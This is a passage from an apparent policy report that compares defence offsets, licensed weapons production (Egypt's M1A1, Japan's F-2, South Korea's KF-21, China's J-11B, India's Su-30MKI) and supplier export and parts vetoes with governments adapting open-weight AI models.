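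Exporters' complaints that too much technology gets out are also evidence of what offsets delivered. *Defense Trade* (Schinasi, 2004), testimony by an official of the US Government Accountability Office, describes an American subcontractor whose main contractor required it to license its subsystem to a foreign company. The foreign company later developed a similar subsystem and competed against the subcontractor. In 2025 the US Trade Representative listed South Korea's offset rules as a trade barrier for the first time (Yang, 2025, *"Demands for Technology Transfer Are Unfair," Says Trade Barriers Report*).

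Brauer and Dunne allow for exceptions, so these cases are compatible with their verdict. Britain and Italy already had strong aerospace industries. Embraer is more interesting because Brazil was a much less likely place for a world-class aircraft manufacturer. But one success is not enough to tell how much of it was due to the offsets, since Embraer might have found another way to get the same technology.

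### Weak points in the evidence

Governments and companies treat offset contracts as confidential, which affects nearly all of this research. Confer warns that conclusions are difficult to validate and often reflect the writer's interests, and quotes Brauer and Dunne's observation that very few countries have formally and independently audited even one offset contract. In the United States, the Commerce Department's public reports last gave figures by country in 2007, according to Hobbs's comparison of them, so outsiders cannot easily match what American firms promised a particular buyer with what happened there. Secrecy may also make offsets look worse than they are, since the deals that become public tend to be scandals, as in South Africa, where the files came out because of corruption allegations.

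A harder problem is the lack of a comparison group. Measuring what an offset achieved requires knowing how the same firms would have done without it, and countries that demand offsets differ from those that do not. Schinasi told Congress that companies often did not know whether a particular offset had won or lost them business, and that technology also crosses borders through ordinary joint ventures and takeovers. Schinasi was discussing the American economy, but a researcher in Malaysia or India would have the same difficulty.

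South Africa's officials ignored the problem. In 2002 and 2003, Saab paid for a campaign advertising the country to Swedish tourists. The trade department credited Saab with the whole increase in Scandinavian visitors up to 2011, although South Africa hosted the football World Cup in 2010. It counted $150 a day for 17 days for each additional visitor, which gave Saab $627 million in credits.

Almost all of the statistics measure money, or credits that stand for money, rather than skill, and a factory can learn more from a $1 million training course than from a $50 million order. Britain's experience after 2012 is better evidence than any credit total, because companies kept their work there when nothing obliged them to. But this shows at most that Britain is a good place to make things, not that its firms can design the next aircraft.

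### Counting a fine-tuned model as technology acquired

A government that adapts a foreign model can make the same accounting mistake. Suppose a ministry spends €3 million fine-tuning a model that cost its publisher €300 million to train, and announces that the country owns a €300 million national model. It has in effect applied a multiplier of 100. The model may well be worth that much to its users, just as an imported fighter may be worth its price to an air force, but the country's engineers have learned only what they could from €3 million of fine-tuning. The government can inflate the figure without a foreign company's help. Like South Africa's, it both announces the project and judges its success, so it has the same reason to judge generously.

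Brauer and Dunne's finding about cost does not carry over to open weights, because the publisher charges nothing for the download and has no later maintenance contract to recover its costs through. Their finding about technology is more worrying for model builders. In 2015, about 95 percent of the new offset agreements that American firms reported included penalties for failing to deliver. Many buyers learned little even with enforceable contracts, and a state that downloads a model has no contract.

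Adapting a foreign model teaches a team more than much offset work does. The Slovenian team that built GaMS ran its own continued pretraining, which gave it more control over changes to the model, whereas the typical Malaysian offset firm made parts from foreign drawings. Fine-tuning alone teaches less than continued pretraining, and neither teaches a team to make a new base model.

A government could test what its team had learned without any credit system. It could ask the team to rebuild the national model on another publisher's weights, then record how long that took and how much performance the model lost. To test whether the team could train a model from scratch, which is a rarer skill, it could pay the team to train a small one, even if no ministry would use it.

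## Case histories: what countries learned from making weapons under licence

Because the same companies and designers often stay in the business for decades, the history of a single weapons programme can sometimes show whether a factory's engineers could later manage without the supplier. Offset statistics cannot show this. Egypt, Japan, South Korea, China and India all built advanced foreign weapons under licence and hoped to depend less on the supplier afterwards. Some went on to design fighters and tanks, but Egypt was still assembling kits more than twenty years after it began.

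### From kits to designs

Licensed production usually begins at the end of the manufacturing process. The supplier ships a kit of finished parts, and local workers assemble, test and paint the weapon. In later batches the factory makes more of the parts itself, starting with the easy ones. A few countries then modify the weapon, and fewer still design its successor.

| Step | What the country does | Know-how it needs |
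|---|---|---|
| Assembling kits | Joins the supplier's finished parts and tests the result | Assembly procedures, quality control |
| Making simple parts | Produces items such as wheels, tracks and brackets | Ordinary metalworking to the supplier's drawings |
| Making difficult parts | Produces hulls, wings or engine sections from raw material | Special machines and processes that drawings describe only in part |
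| Altering the weapon | Fits a new radar, gun or wing and makes everything work together | Systems integration, design data, access to software |
| Designing a new one | Sets the requirements and chooses shape, materials and subsystems | Long experience of design trade-offs, testing and failure |

The widest gap that licensed production leaves is between knowing how to make a weapon and knowing how to alter it. Suppose a drawing specifies a wing spar 12 millimetres thick. A factory can machine that spar perfectly for twenty years without learning whether 10 millimetres would be enough, because the answer is in the designer's calculations and test results, which licences rarely include. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell 1995), a US Air Force-funded history of the Japanese F-2 fighter, makes the same point about aircraft. A licensee learns manufacturing and management, but the designers made their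 choices years before the licensee arrived.

Altering a weapon such as a combat aircraft also requires systems integration, the work of getting its radar, computers, engine and armament to function together. A heavier radar in the nose shifts the aircraft's balance, draws more power and gives off more heat, so one change forces several others. Engineers learn systems integration mostly by trial and error.

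Local content, the share of a weapon that a country makes at home, is a poor guide to what its engineers know. *JF-17 Aircraft Exports*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, puts Pakistan's share of the JF-17 fighter at 58 percent, but China's Chengdu company supplies the design and technology, and the engine is Russian or Chinese.

### Egypt: the M1A1 tank

Egypt had a written plan for moving through these steps, and American auditors checked its progress. In 1984 the Pentagon agreed to spend $150 million of Egypt's American military aid on designing and starting up a tank factory near Cairo. Egypt added $605 million of its own. In 1988 the two governments settled on the American M1A1. *Tank Coproduction in Egypt* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, gives the order as 524 tanks, 25 of them complete and 499 for Egypt to build.

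The plan had six stages. In the first, Egyptian workers attached turrets to hulls and painted the tanks, using only American parts. In the second, they would weld on small fittings, and the factory would begin making road wheels and tracks. Workers would machine the hull and assemble the turret in the third stage, do structural welding in the fourth, and cut and weld sections of the hull in the last two. For security reasons, the United States kept the special armour, fire-control system, engine and transmission to itself throughout, so Egypt could not have built a whole M1A1 even if the plan had succeeded.

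It did not get that far. In 1992 the programme's estimated cost rose by $311 million. To stay within budget, Egypt and the US Army cancelled the American funding for new manufacturing techniques in stages three to six, which American tank experts considered the important ones. Egypt could have paid for the training itself, but US officials in Cairo doubted that it had the money.

Building the tanks in Egypt also cost more than buying them complete. GAO calculated that complete American tanks would have cost $1.9 billion, or $3.6 million each. Building them in Egypt raised that to $2.7 billion, or $5.2 million each, and $6 million each if the factory found no other work. The extra $820 million included $236 million for American technical assistance and only $8 million for Egyptian labour. Meanwhile, Egypt lacked the money for the special fuel trucks the new tanks needed.

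Egyptian officials replied that the factory would eventually build 1,500 tanks, which would spread the cost. The auditors called this speculative, but the Egyptians were partly right. Defense Industry Daily's *US and Egypt Prepare to Resume Co-Production of M1A1 Abrams* (2015) counts 880 tanks by 2007 and orders that would bring the total to 1,130. The later batches probably made each tank cheaper, but they did not take Egypt much further up the steps. The eleventh batch, requested in 2011, still consisted of American kits with American engines and guns, and about 35 contractor staff were to come with them for up to three years. Egypt also depends on the United States to renew the fleet. PolicyRisk's *US Approves $4.7 Billion Tank Upgrades for Egypt's Abrams Fleet* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Washington notified Congress of a plan to upgrade 555 of the tanks for $4.69 billion in American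 military financing.

Learning may never have been the programme's main purpose. State Department officials told GAO that they had approved it chiefly for political reasons, because Egypt regarded it as a sign of American commitment. Egyptian officials also expected it to provide nearly 22,000 work years of employment. The programme did better on those aims than on learning.

### Japan: from the F-15 to the F-2

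Japan started from a much stronger position. Its companies had built American fighters under licence since the 1950s, and in the late 1970s they obtained a licence to build the F-15, then the newest and best fighter in the US Air Force. No other country has received one. Japan acquired a little over 200 F-15s, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries assembled or built nearly all of them in Japan.

Under pressure from Congress to transfer less technology, the Pentagon withheld some of the software, the whole electronic warfare system and the hot core of the engine. American companies supplied these as sealed units for Japanese workers to install. Japanese officials asked for more at annual review meetings and often got it, including methods for processing and bonding composite materials. Lorell reports that the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had 40 technical experts at Japanese companies at the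 programme's height. Congressional auditors later studied 40 of the Japanese contractors and found that only ten made closely related parts for both the F-15 and American airliners. The know-how had helped Japan's military industry much more than its commercial one.

Japanese officials knew that they would not learn to design a fighter by building the F-15 under licence, so they looked for cheaper practice. Engineers put 47 new items, including an American radar and computer, into the old F-4 fighter. Most of the items already worked, so the job was almost entirely integration. The government also dropped a plan to build an American naval helicopter under licence. Instead, it bought two bare airframes and had Japanese companies fit them with their own electronics. Government laboratories also funded research on flight controls, composite wings and radar.

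Japan's military research budget was small, well under $1 billion a year around 1990, when the United States spent $36.5 billion. Civilian industry made up much of the difference. *Global Arms Trade* (1991), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a radar project at Mitsubishi Electric that the defence ministry's laboratories supported from 1973. The laboratories did not pay to develop the radar's chips, which came from the company's own commercial research.

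By 1985 Japan wanted to design its own next fighter. Washington objected, partly because it feared a more independent arms industry would lead to a more independent security policy. In 1988, after years of pressure, Japan agreed to develop a modified American F-16, first called the FS-X and later the F-2. This time Japan bought design knowledge. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) reports that Mitsubishi received the F-16's design data under a $60 million licence, whereas earlier foreign builders of the F-16 had received only data for making and operating it. Japanese engineers used the data to change nearly everything. They lengthened the fuselage, enlarged the wing by 25 percent and built it from composite material, and installed Japanese radar and electronics.

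The worst dispute was over the flight-control software. The F-16 and F-2 are deliberately unstable to make them agile, and a pilot can fly them only because a computer constantly adjusts the control surfaces. To modify this software, engineers need its source code, the version people can read and edit. In 1989, many members of Congress objected to handing technology to a trade rival, and the US government decided to withhold the code. Japan could have the software only if the F-16's manufacturer wrote it in the United States with minimal Japanese participation. A new wing changes how an aircraft responds, so the software must change with it, and Japan would have needed American help with each later alteration.

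Japan wrote its own software instead. US Air Force officials doubted that it could, because Japanese companies had little experience with such systems. In 1993 the Air Force offered to test the software on American aircraft, but Japanese officials declined. The first prototype flew in 1995, about two years late. By then Washington had agreed to classify the software as Japanese technology rather than as derived from the F-16. American officials thought the software was the most likely of four reclassified items to deserve a technical visit, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997).

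Lorell concludes that American policy was self-defeating. The Pentagon had pushed the F-16 on Japan to prevent it from developing its own fighter, but each refusal gave Japan a reason to develop more of the aircraft itself. The Pentagon told GAO that its reports had exaggerated the American contribution to Japan's abilities. GAO replied that several experts thought Japan had gained technology that would otherwise have cost it considerable time and money, though it had not tried to measure the gain. GAO wrote the reports for a Congress worried about helping a competitor, so they may lean towards finding that Japan benefited.

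The engine was different because its critical technologies stayed in the United States, although Japanese industry would make an average of 60 percent of each American engine under licence. GAO found that the engine technology Japan did receive roughly matched what it had already received for the F-15. The aircraft was also expensive. Its estimated development cost had risen by 70 percent by 1992, and each production aircraft would cost about $80 million. American companies did about 40 percent of the work. Japan planned to buy 130 aircraft but bought 94. It is now developing its next fighter with Britain and Italy, as a partner rather than a licensee.

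### South Korea: from the K1 to the K2 and KF-21

Congress had the Japanese and Egyptian programmes audited because American technology and money were at stake. The evidence for South Korea, China and India is weaker. The main events are public knowledge, but many of the figures are approximate and come from ministries and manufacturers with reason to make their own programmes look good.

South Korea first hired Chrysler's defence division, which had designed the American M1 tank, to design a smaller tank, the K1, to Korean requirements. Hyundai built about 1,000 K1s from the mid-1980s. In the late 1990s it began building a version with a larger gun, and it made nearly 500 of them. The Agency for Defense Development, the state weapons laboratory, then worked with Hyundai to design a new tank, the K2, which entered service in 2014.

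The K2 tank was Korean except for the parts that were hardest to make. The first 100 had German engines and transmissions because the Korean ones were not ready. The next batch had a Korean engine, but the army kept the German transmission because the Korean one had failed its durability tests. Poland still ordered 180 tanks in 2022 and another 180 in 2025. Polish industry is due to build about 60 of the second group, which makes South Korea the licensor.

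South Korea's fighter programme followed the steps in the table almost exactly. Of the 120 F-16s the country ordered in 1991, 12 came complete, 36 came as kits, and Korean workers built the other 72. South Korea then developed a jet trainer, the T-50, with Lockheed Martin, which by then owned the F-16. Lockheed took on some of the hardest parts, including the flight controls.

South Korea's next project was its own fighter, the KF-21. When South Korea agreed to buy 40 American F-35s in 2014, Lockheed Martin promised 25 technologies for the new aircraft as an offset. Lockheed Martin could not transfer four of them without export licences, which the US government refused in April 2015. The four technologies were for integrating an electronically steered radar, an infrared sensor for finding other aircraft, a targeting camera and a radio jammer. South Korea's defence minister asked again in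 October, and the US refused again.

The refusal caused a political scandal in Seoul, but South Korea still built the aircraft. The state laboratory and the Korean company Hanwha developed the radar, which the Israeli company Elta helped test, and other Korean teams developed the remaining three systems. The KF-21 first flew in July 2022, and the government ordered 40 in 2024 and 2025. Its engines are American, and Hanwha makes them under licence.

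### China: from the Su-27 to the J-11B

China bought its first Su-27 fighters from Russia at the start of the 1990s. In 1996 it paid for a licence to build 200 more at Shenyang as the J-11. Russia sent the kits, and the Chinese share of the work was to grow over time. The licence did not include the right to make the engines, and it barred exports.

After receiving roughly 100 kits, China stopped ordering them in the mid-2000s and produced the J-11B. It had the same basic airframe, made lighter in places with composites, and Chinese radar, electronics and missiles. Russia complained that China had copied its aircraft. China had gained control over changes to the aircraft without the supplier's consent, which Japan and South Korea, as American allies, could hardly have attempted. Shenyang's engineers had also spent decades copying and modifying Soviet designs before the first kit arrived.

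China took far longer to master engines than the rest of the aircraft. It had been working on its own engine of this class, the WS-10, since the 1980s, but early examples were so unreliable that the air force kept using Russian engines in some J-11Bs. Its smaller J-10 fighter flew with Russian engines until the late 2010s, as did the first J-20 stealth fighters. In 2015, nearly twenty years after signing the licence, China ordered 24 of Russia's newer Su-35s, which have a more powerful engine. The JF-17, which China designed and builds with Pakistan, also mostly flew with Russian engines until, IDSA reports, Western sanctions on Russia disrupted deliveries.

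### India: the Su-30MKI

India built far more aircraft under licence than China did. It first ordered 50 Su-30s from Russia, and in 2000 it bought a licence for Hindustan Aeronautics, the state aircraft company, to make 140 more in India. Later orders raised the total to 272, of which the company built 222. Production was to move through four phases, from assembling kits to making the airframe from raw material.

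India reached the last phase and still needed Russia. Hindustan Aeronautics continued to import titanium forgings and other materials, as well as many engine components. In 2024 the government ordered 12 more aircraft with an official local content of about 62 percent, and 240 engines with an average of about 54 percent. Some of the foreign content was deliberate, because India had chosen French and Israeli electronics to improve on the Russian ones. India also had some control over modifications. Hindustan Aeronautics strengthened some of the aircraft to carry the heavy BrahMos cruise missile, and one first fired the missile in 2017.

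Indian engineers did learn to design a fighter, but mostly in a different programme. A separate government agency designed the Tejas, a light fighter, starting in the 1980s. American engineers helped with its flight-control software until Washington ended the cooperation after India's nuclear tests in 1998, and the Indian team finished the software alone. The Tejas first flew in 2001 but entered service only in 2016, with an American engine because India's own had fallen short. IDSA says slow production has hurt the aircraft's prospects, and notes that Malaysia chose South Korea's FA-50 instead, which derives from the trainer that South Korea developed with Lockheed Martin.

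### Why some countries learned more

| Country | Main licensed weapon | What the supplier kept back | What the country later did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | M1A1 tank, about 1,100 ordered | Armour, fire control, engine and transmission | Assembled tanks, made some spare parts |
| Japan | F-15, about 200 | Some software, electronic warfare, engine core | Redesigned the F-16 as the F-2 and wrote its flight-control software |
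| South Korea | K1 tank, F-16 | Integration of radar and three other systems for its next fighter | Designed the K2 tank and KF-21 fighter |
| China | Su-27, about 100 of 200 | Engines | Produced the J-11B, and much later its own engines |
| India | Su-30MKI, 222 | Full independence in engines and materials | Altered the Su-30MKI, and designed the Tejas separately |

Japan and South Korea repeated licensed production, but between licences they gave their engineers harder work, such as refitting an old fighter or developing a trainer. Long production runs do not explain the difference in what countries learned, since Egypt made about a thousand tanks and India had assembled Soviet fighters for decades before the Su-30MKI. Different organisations ran India's design work and its largest licensed production line, so the people who learned to build Su-30s were mostly not the people designing the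 Tejas.

Research spending probably mattered most when it began before a supplier refused to share technology. Japan's laboratories had studied flight controls for years before Washington withheld the source code, and South Korea's had already begun work on the kind of radar it was refused in 2015. After the refusals, both countries had to finish that work sooner and at greater expense. Egypt had no comparable research behind its tank factory, so when the training money ended, nothing replaced it.

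A rival supplier helps a buyer get better terms only if the buyer can afford the rival's product. Before the F-15 deal, Japan was considering French, Swedish and other European fighters, and the Pentagon argued that Japan would build one of those if it could not make the F-15. Japan had also shown that it would build a fighter of its own. It approved the F-1 in 1972, partly because the Pentagon had refused to license the simpler F-5E, according to an account that Lorell cites. Egypt looked at British, French, German and Swedish tanks, but it would have had to pay for those itself, whereas American grants covered most of the cost of the M1A1.

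The cases differ most on how much access to design knowledge mattered. The F-16 data clearly saved Japan time, and South Korea learned from working alongside Lockheed Martin's designers. But China produced the J-11B without the supplier's help, relying on a large body of engineers and the aircraft themselves. Design data may speed up development in a country that already has good engineers, but it is less clear how much it would have helped Egypt.

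These five programmes cannot show which of the conditions matters most or how often licensed production succeeds. The Japanese, South Korean and Chinese programmes are famous partly because they succeeded, and Egypt's is well documented because Congress suspected it was wasteful. Many other countries have made weapons under licence without leaving much of a record. Three of these five countries produced an advanced weapon largely of their own, but Confer's wider comparison of industrial countries found that those aiming for a self-sufficient arms industry rarely achieved it. The conditions also tend to occur together. Japan and South Korea had money, good universities and strong electronics companies as well as sensible programmes, and might have learned to build fighters without the licences.

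The lag in engines is much more consistent, since it appears in all five countries. Turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and they survive because of how the manufacturer casts, cools and coats them. An engineer who takes the engine apart can measure a blade exactly and still not know how to make one that lasts.

Model weights have the same drawback. A team that downloads a model starts at the fourth step in the table, altering a finished product without having made any of it. This is a better starting point than Egypt had, but the team cannot work out the publisher's methods from the weights, just as an engineer cannot work out a manufacturer's methods from a turbine blade. Fully open models such as Switzerland's Apertus come closer to the F-16 design package. A government that wants its team to learn would benefit from having it study one of these, even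 if its ministries use a better model.

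## Case histories: suppliers that blocked exports, parts or updates

All five of those countries struggled with engines, and a country that cannot make a vital part depends on a government that can withhold it. That government may forbid the sale of the finished weapon to anyone else, which limits the country's control over transfer. It may stop sending spare parts, which limits control over use, or hold back the software and data that keep the weapon effective, which limits control over renewal. Suppliers have done this to friends as well as enemies, and have often gained less from it than they wanted.

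### Permission to export

American military parts stay subject to American law after export. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a foreign company that puts an American engine in its own fighter needs the State Department's consent to sell that fighter to a third country, even if no other part is American.

Early in 1977, the new Carter administration blocked Israel from selling 24 Kfir fighters to Ecuador, a sale Israel had agreed to at the end of 1976. Israel had developed the Kfir from a French design after France embargoed fighters in 1967 that Israel had already paid for. The sale needed American approval because the Kfir used an American engine, the General Electric J79. JTA's *Allon Hopes U.S. Will Reverse Decision to Block Kfir Sale* reports that the State Department cited a policy, at least 15 years old, of not supplying advanced aircraft to Latin America.

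Israel bore the loss when Washington blocked its sale of Kfir aircraft to Ecuador, although Washington had no quarrel with Israel over the deal. *Sale of Kfir Aircraft to Ecuador* (1977), a US State Department cable from the embassy in Tel Aviv, quotes Foreign Minister Yigal Allon telling parliament that the deal was worth $151 million, of which $90 million was value added in Israel. Without it, Allon said, Israel might no longer be able to build the Kfir on reasonable terms. An Israeli columnist quoted in the cable blamed the manufacturer, which had apparently closed the deal before getting US approval, hoping Washington would not dare to undo it.

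The veto did not last. JTA's *U.S. Favors Israel's Sale of Kfir Warplanes to Taiwan* reported that the administration favoured selling the Kfir to Taiwan while it was blocking the sale to Ecuador, and by 1980 it was letting Israel market the aircraft in Mexico. Ecuador bought French Mirage F1s in the meantime, then 12 Kfirs in 1981. In the mid-1990s Washington approved the sale of eight more, but asked Israel further questions after Peru objected, Flight International reported. Four of the aircraft were ready for delivery at the time.

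Sweden's Viggen fighter, made by Saab, had the same weakness because its engine was a Swedish-built version of an American Pratt & Whitney design. In 1978 India was choosing a new strike aircraft, and Saab believed it had won with an offer of 40 aircraft from Sweden and 120 built in India (National Security Journal's *JAS 39 Gripen*). Building the aircraft in India required the engine licence, but the US government would not let Sweden transfer it because it wanted to keep new types of advanced aircraft out of South Asia.

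The veto was probably not decisive, although Saab's people remember it that way. Robert Blackwill, a White House official, wrote at the time that the Viggen "won't win the competition" anyway. India was also considering the British Jaguar and the French Mirage F1. Sher Singh, the minister of state for defence, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, in August 1978 that the United States did not "come into the picture" for either. India chose the Jaguar that October.

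American officials had asked Britain not to sell Jaguar aircraft to India. The British replied that they had made a political commitment to India in 1975, and that breaking it would cause serious problems between the two countries. *'I think we cannot refuse the order'*, a history of the deal, argues that Britain would not put its economy second to American non-proliferation policy. In April 1979 the secretary of state turned down an Indian request for an American navigation system for the Jaguars (Vance (1979), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*). The United States could withhold a part, but it had no legal power over the aircraft and had failed to persuade Britain.

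Sweden still wanted American engines afterwards, and was already asking for a newer one for a planned light attack aircraft. The US arms control agency warned that a refusal would lead Sweden to choose a British engine and show other suppliers that they could profit from American restraint. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* recommended approval, partly to make up for the Viggen, on condition that only Swedish forces used the engines. Carter agreed. Sweden later cancelled the aircraft, but Saab's next fighter, the Gripen, also has an American engine.

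In 2025 Colombia picked the Gripen to replace its old Kfirs. Defence outlets reported that Washington meant to withhold the jet's American engine so that Colombia would buy F-16s instead. 19FortyFive's *Sweden Built The JAS 39 Gripen To Be Free Of America*, an opinion article, treats this as Washington using a veto that had been idle for 25 years. Saab denied that the sale had been blocked and said it held all the licences it needed. Colombia signed a contract for 17 Gripens in November 2025, so Saab's version looks closer to the truth, although Washington may have hinted at a refusal and then dropped it.

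The article explains more convincingly why Saab accepted the risk. Saab rejected a European engine, the EJ200, because the company would have had to pay to adapt it to a single-engine aircraft. Saab has since reportedly offered customers a Gripen without the American engine, but none has been willing to pay for it. In terms of the leverage formula, a substitute exists, but switching to it costs more than buyers expect ever to lose from the veto.

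### Turkey's engines

Suppliers have blocked Turkey more often than most countries. Its T129 attack helicopter is an Italian design that Turkey builds under licence, with engines from a joint venture between Rolls-Royce and the American company Honeywell. In 2018 Turkey agreed to sell 30 of them to Pakistan for $1.5 billion, but the United States declined to license the engines for export. Turkey hired a Washington lobbying firm and began work on its own engine, according to The Week's *Pakistan junks deal for Turkish helicopters, hopeful of getting Chinese gunships* (2022). Pakistan kept extending the deadline. In March 2021 a Turkish presidential spokesman admitted that the United States had blocked the sale and said Pakistan would probably buy from China (Herschelman, *Turkey admits US blocking of its attack helicopter sale to Pakistan*). Pakistan cancelled in January 2022, and its army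 now flies the Chinese Z-10ME.

Punishing Turkey for buying Russia's S-400 air-defence system in 2019 is the usual explanation for Washington's refusal to license the T129 helicopter's engines for Pakistan, but it cannot have been the only reason. The United States let the same engines go to the Philippines, which received its first T129s at about the time Pakistan gave up. An export licence depends on the final user as well as the manufacturer, and Pakistan's closeness to China may have counted against it. If so, the refusal was counterproductive. Pakistan's army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, cited the T129 when explaining why military cooperation with China was growing, according to Defense Mirror's *Philippines Receives Turkish T-129 Helicopters, Pakistan Confirms U.S. Denied Export license*.

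Bangladesh seems to have fared better. Defence Security Asia's *US Quietly Clears Engine Export for Türkiye's T129 ATAK to Bangladesh* infers American approval from an entry in the arms-transfer database of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The entry lists 12 engines for six helicopters. Neither the State Department nor the Pentagon has announced an approval. A database entry is weak evidence of a licence, and only delivery would confirm one.

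Turkey is the clearest case of a buyer replacing a part that its supplier had blocked. In April 2021 Canada cancelled 29 export permits for Turkey after finding that Turkey had let Canadian technology reach the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. The permits covered the cameras on Turkey's best-selling drone, the TB2. Turkey switched to a camera made by the Turkish company Aselsan. In *How Turkey Bypasses Western Arms Embargoes*, Bekdil (2021) thought this camera might take years to mature and might put buyers off, but Turkey went on selling the drone widely. By the time Canada relaxed its ban in early 2024, Turkey needed the Canadian cameras much less.

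An engine is harder to replace than a camera. Turkey's new fighter, the KAAN, uses the American F110 engine, and Turkey had received only ten when Washington suspended the export licence over the S-400. On 24 June 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a new engine sale, worth about $700 million. Several members introduced a resolution to stop it, but neither chamber voted before the review period ended on 9 July (Hürriyet Daily News' *KAAN engine sale clears US congressional review stage*). The manufacturer's chief executive said later that month that the company had its export licence.

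Turkey still owned the S-400 missiles when it got this licence. Seven years of sanctions, withheld engines and exclusion from the F-35 fighter programme had only made it more determined to build its own engine. Quwa's *US Congress Clears the Way for GE F110 Engines* reports that Turkey plans to put a domestic engine in the KAAN from around 2032, and that Indonesia, which has ordered 48 of the jets, made freedom from American licensing a condition of its purchase. New fighter engines have usually taken longer than their designers hoped, so Washington will probably keep its veto for some years after that date.

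### Germany and the Typhoon

After the Khashoggi murder, Germany's arms embargo held up Britain's Typhoon sales to Saudi Arabia. Spindel writes that Britain and France wanted to lift the European embargo sooner, while Germany wanted to keep it as a punishment. Germany dropped its objection to the sales in January 2024, citing Saudi help in shooting down missiles aimed at Israel. By then the embargo had lasted more than five years without any obvious effect on how Saudi Arabia treated its critics.

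The decision did affect how Saudi Arabia thought about buying Typhoons. RAND's *Lessons for Industrial Resilience* (2024) mentions press suggestions that Riyadh might split its next order between Britain and France, and suggests that it may have wanted to reduce the risk of trouble over spare parts. Britain therefore stood to lose business because of another country's decision. Israel, Sweden and Turkey were in a similar position, and in all of these cases the exporter lost at least as much as the country the supplier was trying to keep weapons from.

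### Spare parts: Iran's F-14s

Iran is the most severe test of what happens when a supplier cuts off parts. It was the only foreign country to fly the F-14, at the time one of the world's most advanced fighters, and had received 79 before the 1979 revolution. The United States then embargoed military supplies. In 1981 an Iranian agent wrote to the manufacturer, Grumman, asking for parts, but Washington refused the company a licence to sell them (The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force*).

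Iraq invaded in September 1980, and American intelligence estimated how many of Iran's fighters could still fly. These figures are from the CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984):

| Fighter | Held, September 1980 | Operational | Held, July 1984 | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4 | 195 | 98 | 80 | 35 |
| F-5 | 175 | 105 | 80 | 20 |
| F-14 | 76 | 30 | 70 | 15 at most |

Iran lost only six F-14s in combat, but most of the rest could not fly. Mechanics stripped grounded aircraft for parts until there was almost nothing left to take. Several countries flew the F-4, so Iran could buy parts for it on the grey market at inflated prices and by roundabout routes. F-14 parts came only from the United States, and the CIA called them "almost impossible to obtain".

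The embargo does not fully explain the decline. The F-5 was also a common aircraft, yet the share of F-5s able to fly fell from 60 percent to 25 percent, a larger drop than for either of the other types. The new government had purged more than a third of its qualified fighter pilots before the war, and the CIA describes ground technicians sabotaging aircraft because they resented the pilots. Air & Space's *Persian Cats*, based on interviews with Iranian airmen, attributes the decline to a shortage of trained mechanics rather than parts, and puts the number of working F-14s at 40 in 1984 and 25 in 1986. The CIA's lower figures are probably more accurate, because it had satellite photographs and the airmen's pride gave them a reason to remember a stronger force. In both accounts, the fleet shrank quickly but never stopped flying.

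Iran still used its remaining F-14s to guard its main oil terminal, and pilots recall Iraqi formations turning back when one appeared. Iran's supply of the aircraft's long-range Phoenix missiles also ran down, and it stopped using them in 1986 for lack of batteries. The United States broke its own embargo in 1985 and 1986, when it secretly sold Iran other missiles and air-defence parts, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon.

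After the war, the number of flyable F-14s may at times have been two or three dozen, though few of those were fully fit for combat. The aviation historian Tom Cooper, cited in The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*, estimated that about ten still worked when the war of 2026 began. Israeli air strikes in 2025 and 2026 destroyed most or all of what was left. Iran had kept some of these very complicated aircraft flying for 47 years after being cut off from its only supplier, though for most of that time the fleet was at perhaps a fifth of its original strength.

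A ministry that could no longer buy AI chips would be better off than Iran. It could strip some servers to keep others running, as Iran did with its aircraft, and it would find parts more easily because thousands of data centres around the world use the same chips. In that respect, the chips are more like the F-4 than the F-14.

### Updates: the F-35 and the F-16

A modern fighter also depends on data. The F-35's computer compares the radar signals its sensors pick up with a library of known threats, called a mission data file, to show the pilot which threats are nearby and how to avoid them. When an adversary fields a new radar or changes how an old one transmits, engineers have to revise the library. For most customers, laboratories at an American air base in Florida do this work, some of them staffed partly by allies. An F-35 with an old file will still fly and fire, but it will gradually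 become worse at recognising threats.

This arrangement became a political issue in March 2025, after President Trump suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German radar maker, told the newspaper *Bild* that an F-35 "kill switch" was more than a rumour, but added that Washington could more easily ground the aircraft by cutting off its mission planning system. The governments concerned mostly denied that a switch existed. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was none. Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and Switzerland's defence ministry said it could use its F-35s without anyone's permission.

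The denials are probably accurate, and nobody has produced evidence of a switch. But the United States would not need one, because it controls the software, most of the mission data and the shared stock of spare parts. GAO reported in 2023 that the Pentagon owns those parts until mechanics install them on an aircraft. Lockheed Martin says customers receive everything they need to operate the F-35 according to their own national requirements, but that is true only as long as deliveries continue. Israel is the main exception among the customers, since it negotiated the right to add its own electronics and software.

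In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that European air forces could "jailbreak" the F-35's software as people do with an iPhone. He gave no details, and even a successful jailbreak would not supply new data on Russian radars. He argued more convincingly that the F-35 would still be better than the alternatives without updates. A customer that believes this has little reason to switch, even if it resents the dependence.

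Ukraine came closest to an actual interruption. Its F-16s, donated by European countries, carry jammers that use a similar library, and in 2024 an American electronic warfare unit reprogrammed the system for Ukraine. In March 2025 *Forbes* reported that the United States had stopped this support. The jammers would have kept working with the data they already held, while Russian crews could change their radars. Neither government has published an account of what stopped or for how long, so this account relies on press reports. The United States restored aid and intelligence on 11 March, about a week after suspending them.

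Mission data is the weapons case most similar to open weights, because the buyer keeps a working copy that goes out of date. A language model should go out of date more slowly, because no enemy is working to make it obsolete, except perhaps in cybersecurity.

### How often the threats worked

| Case | What the supplier withheld | What it apparently wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kfir for Ecuador, 1977 | Engine re-export consent | No advanced fighters in Latin America | Ecuador bought French fighters, and Kfirs four years later |
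| Viggen for India, 1978 | Transfer of the engine licence | No new strike aircraft in South Asia | India bought British Jaguars |
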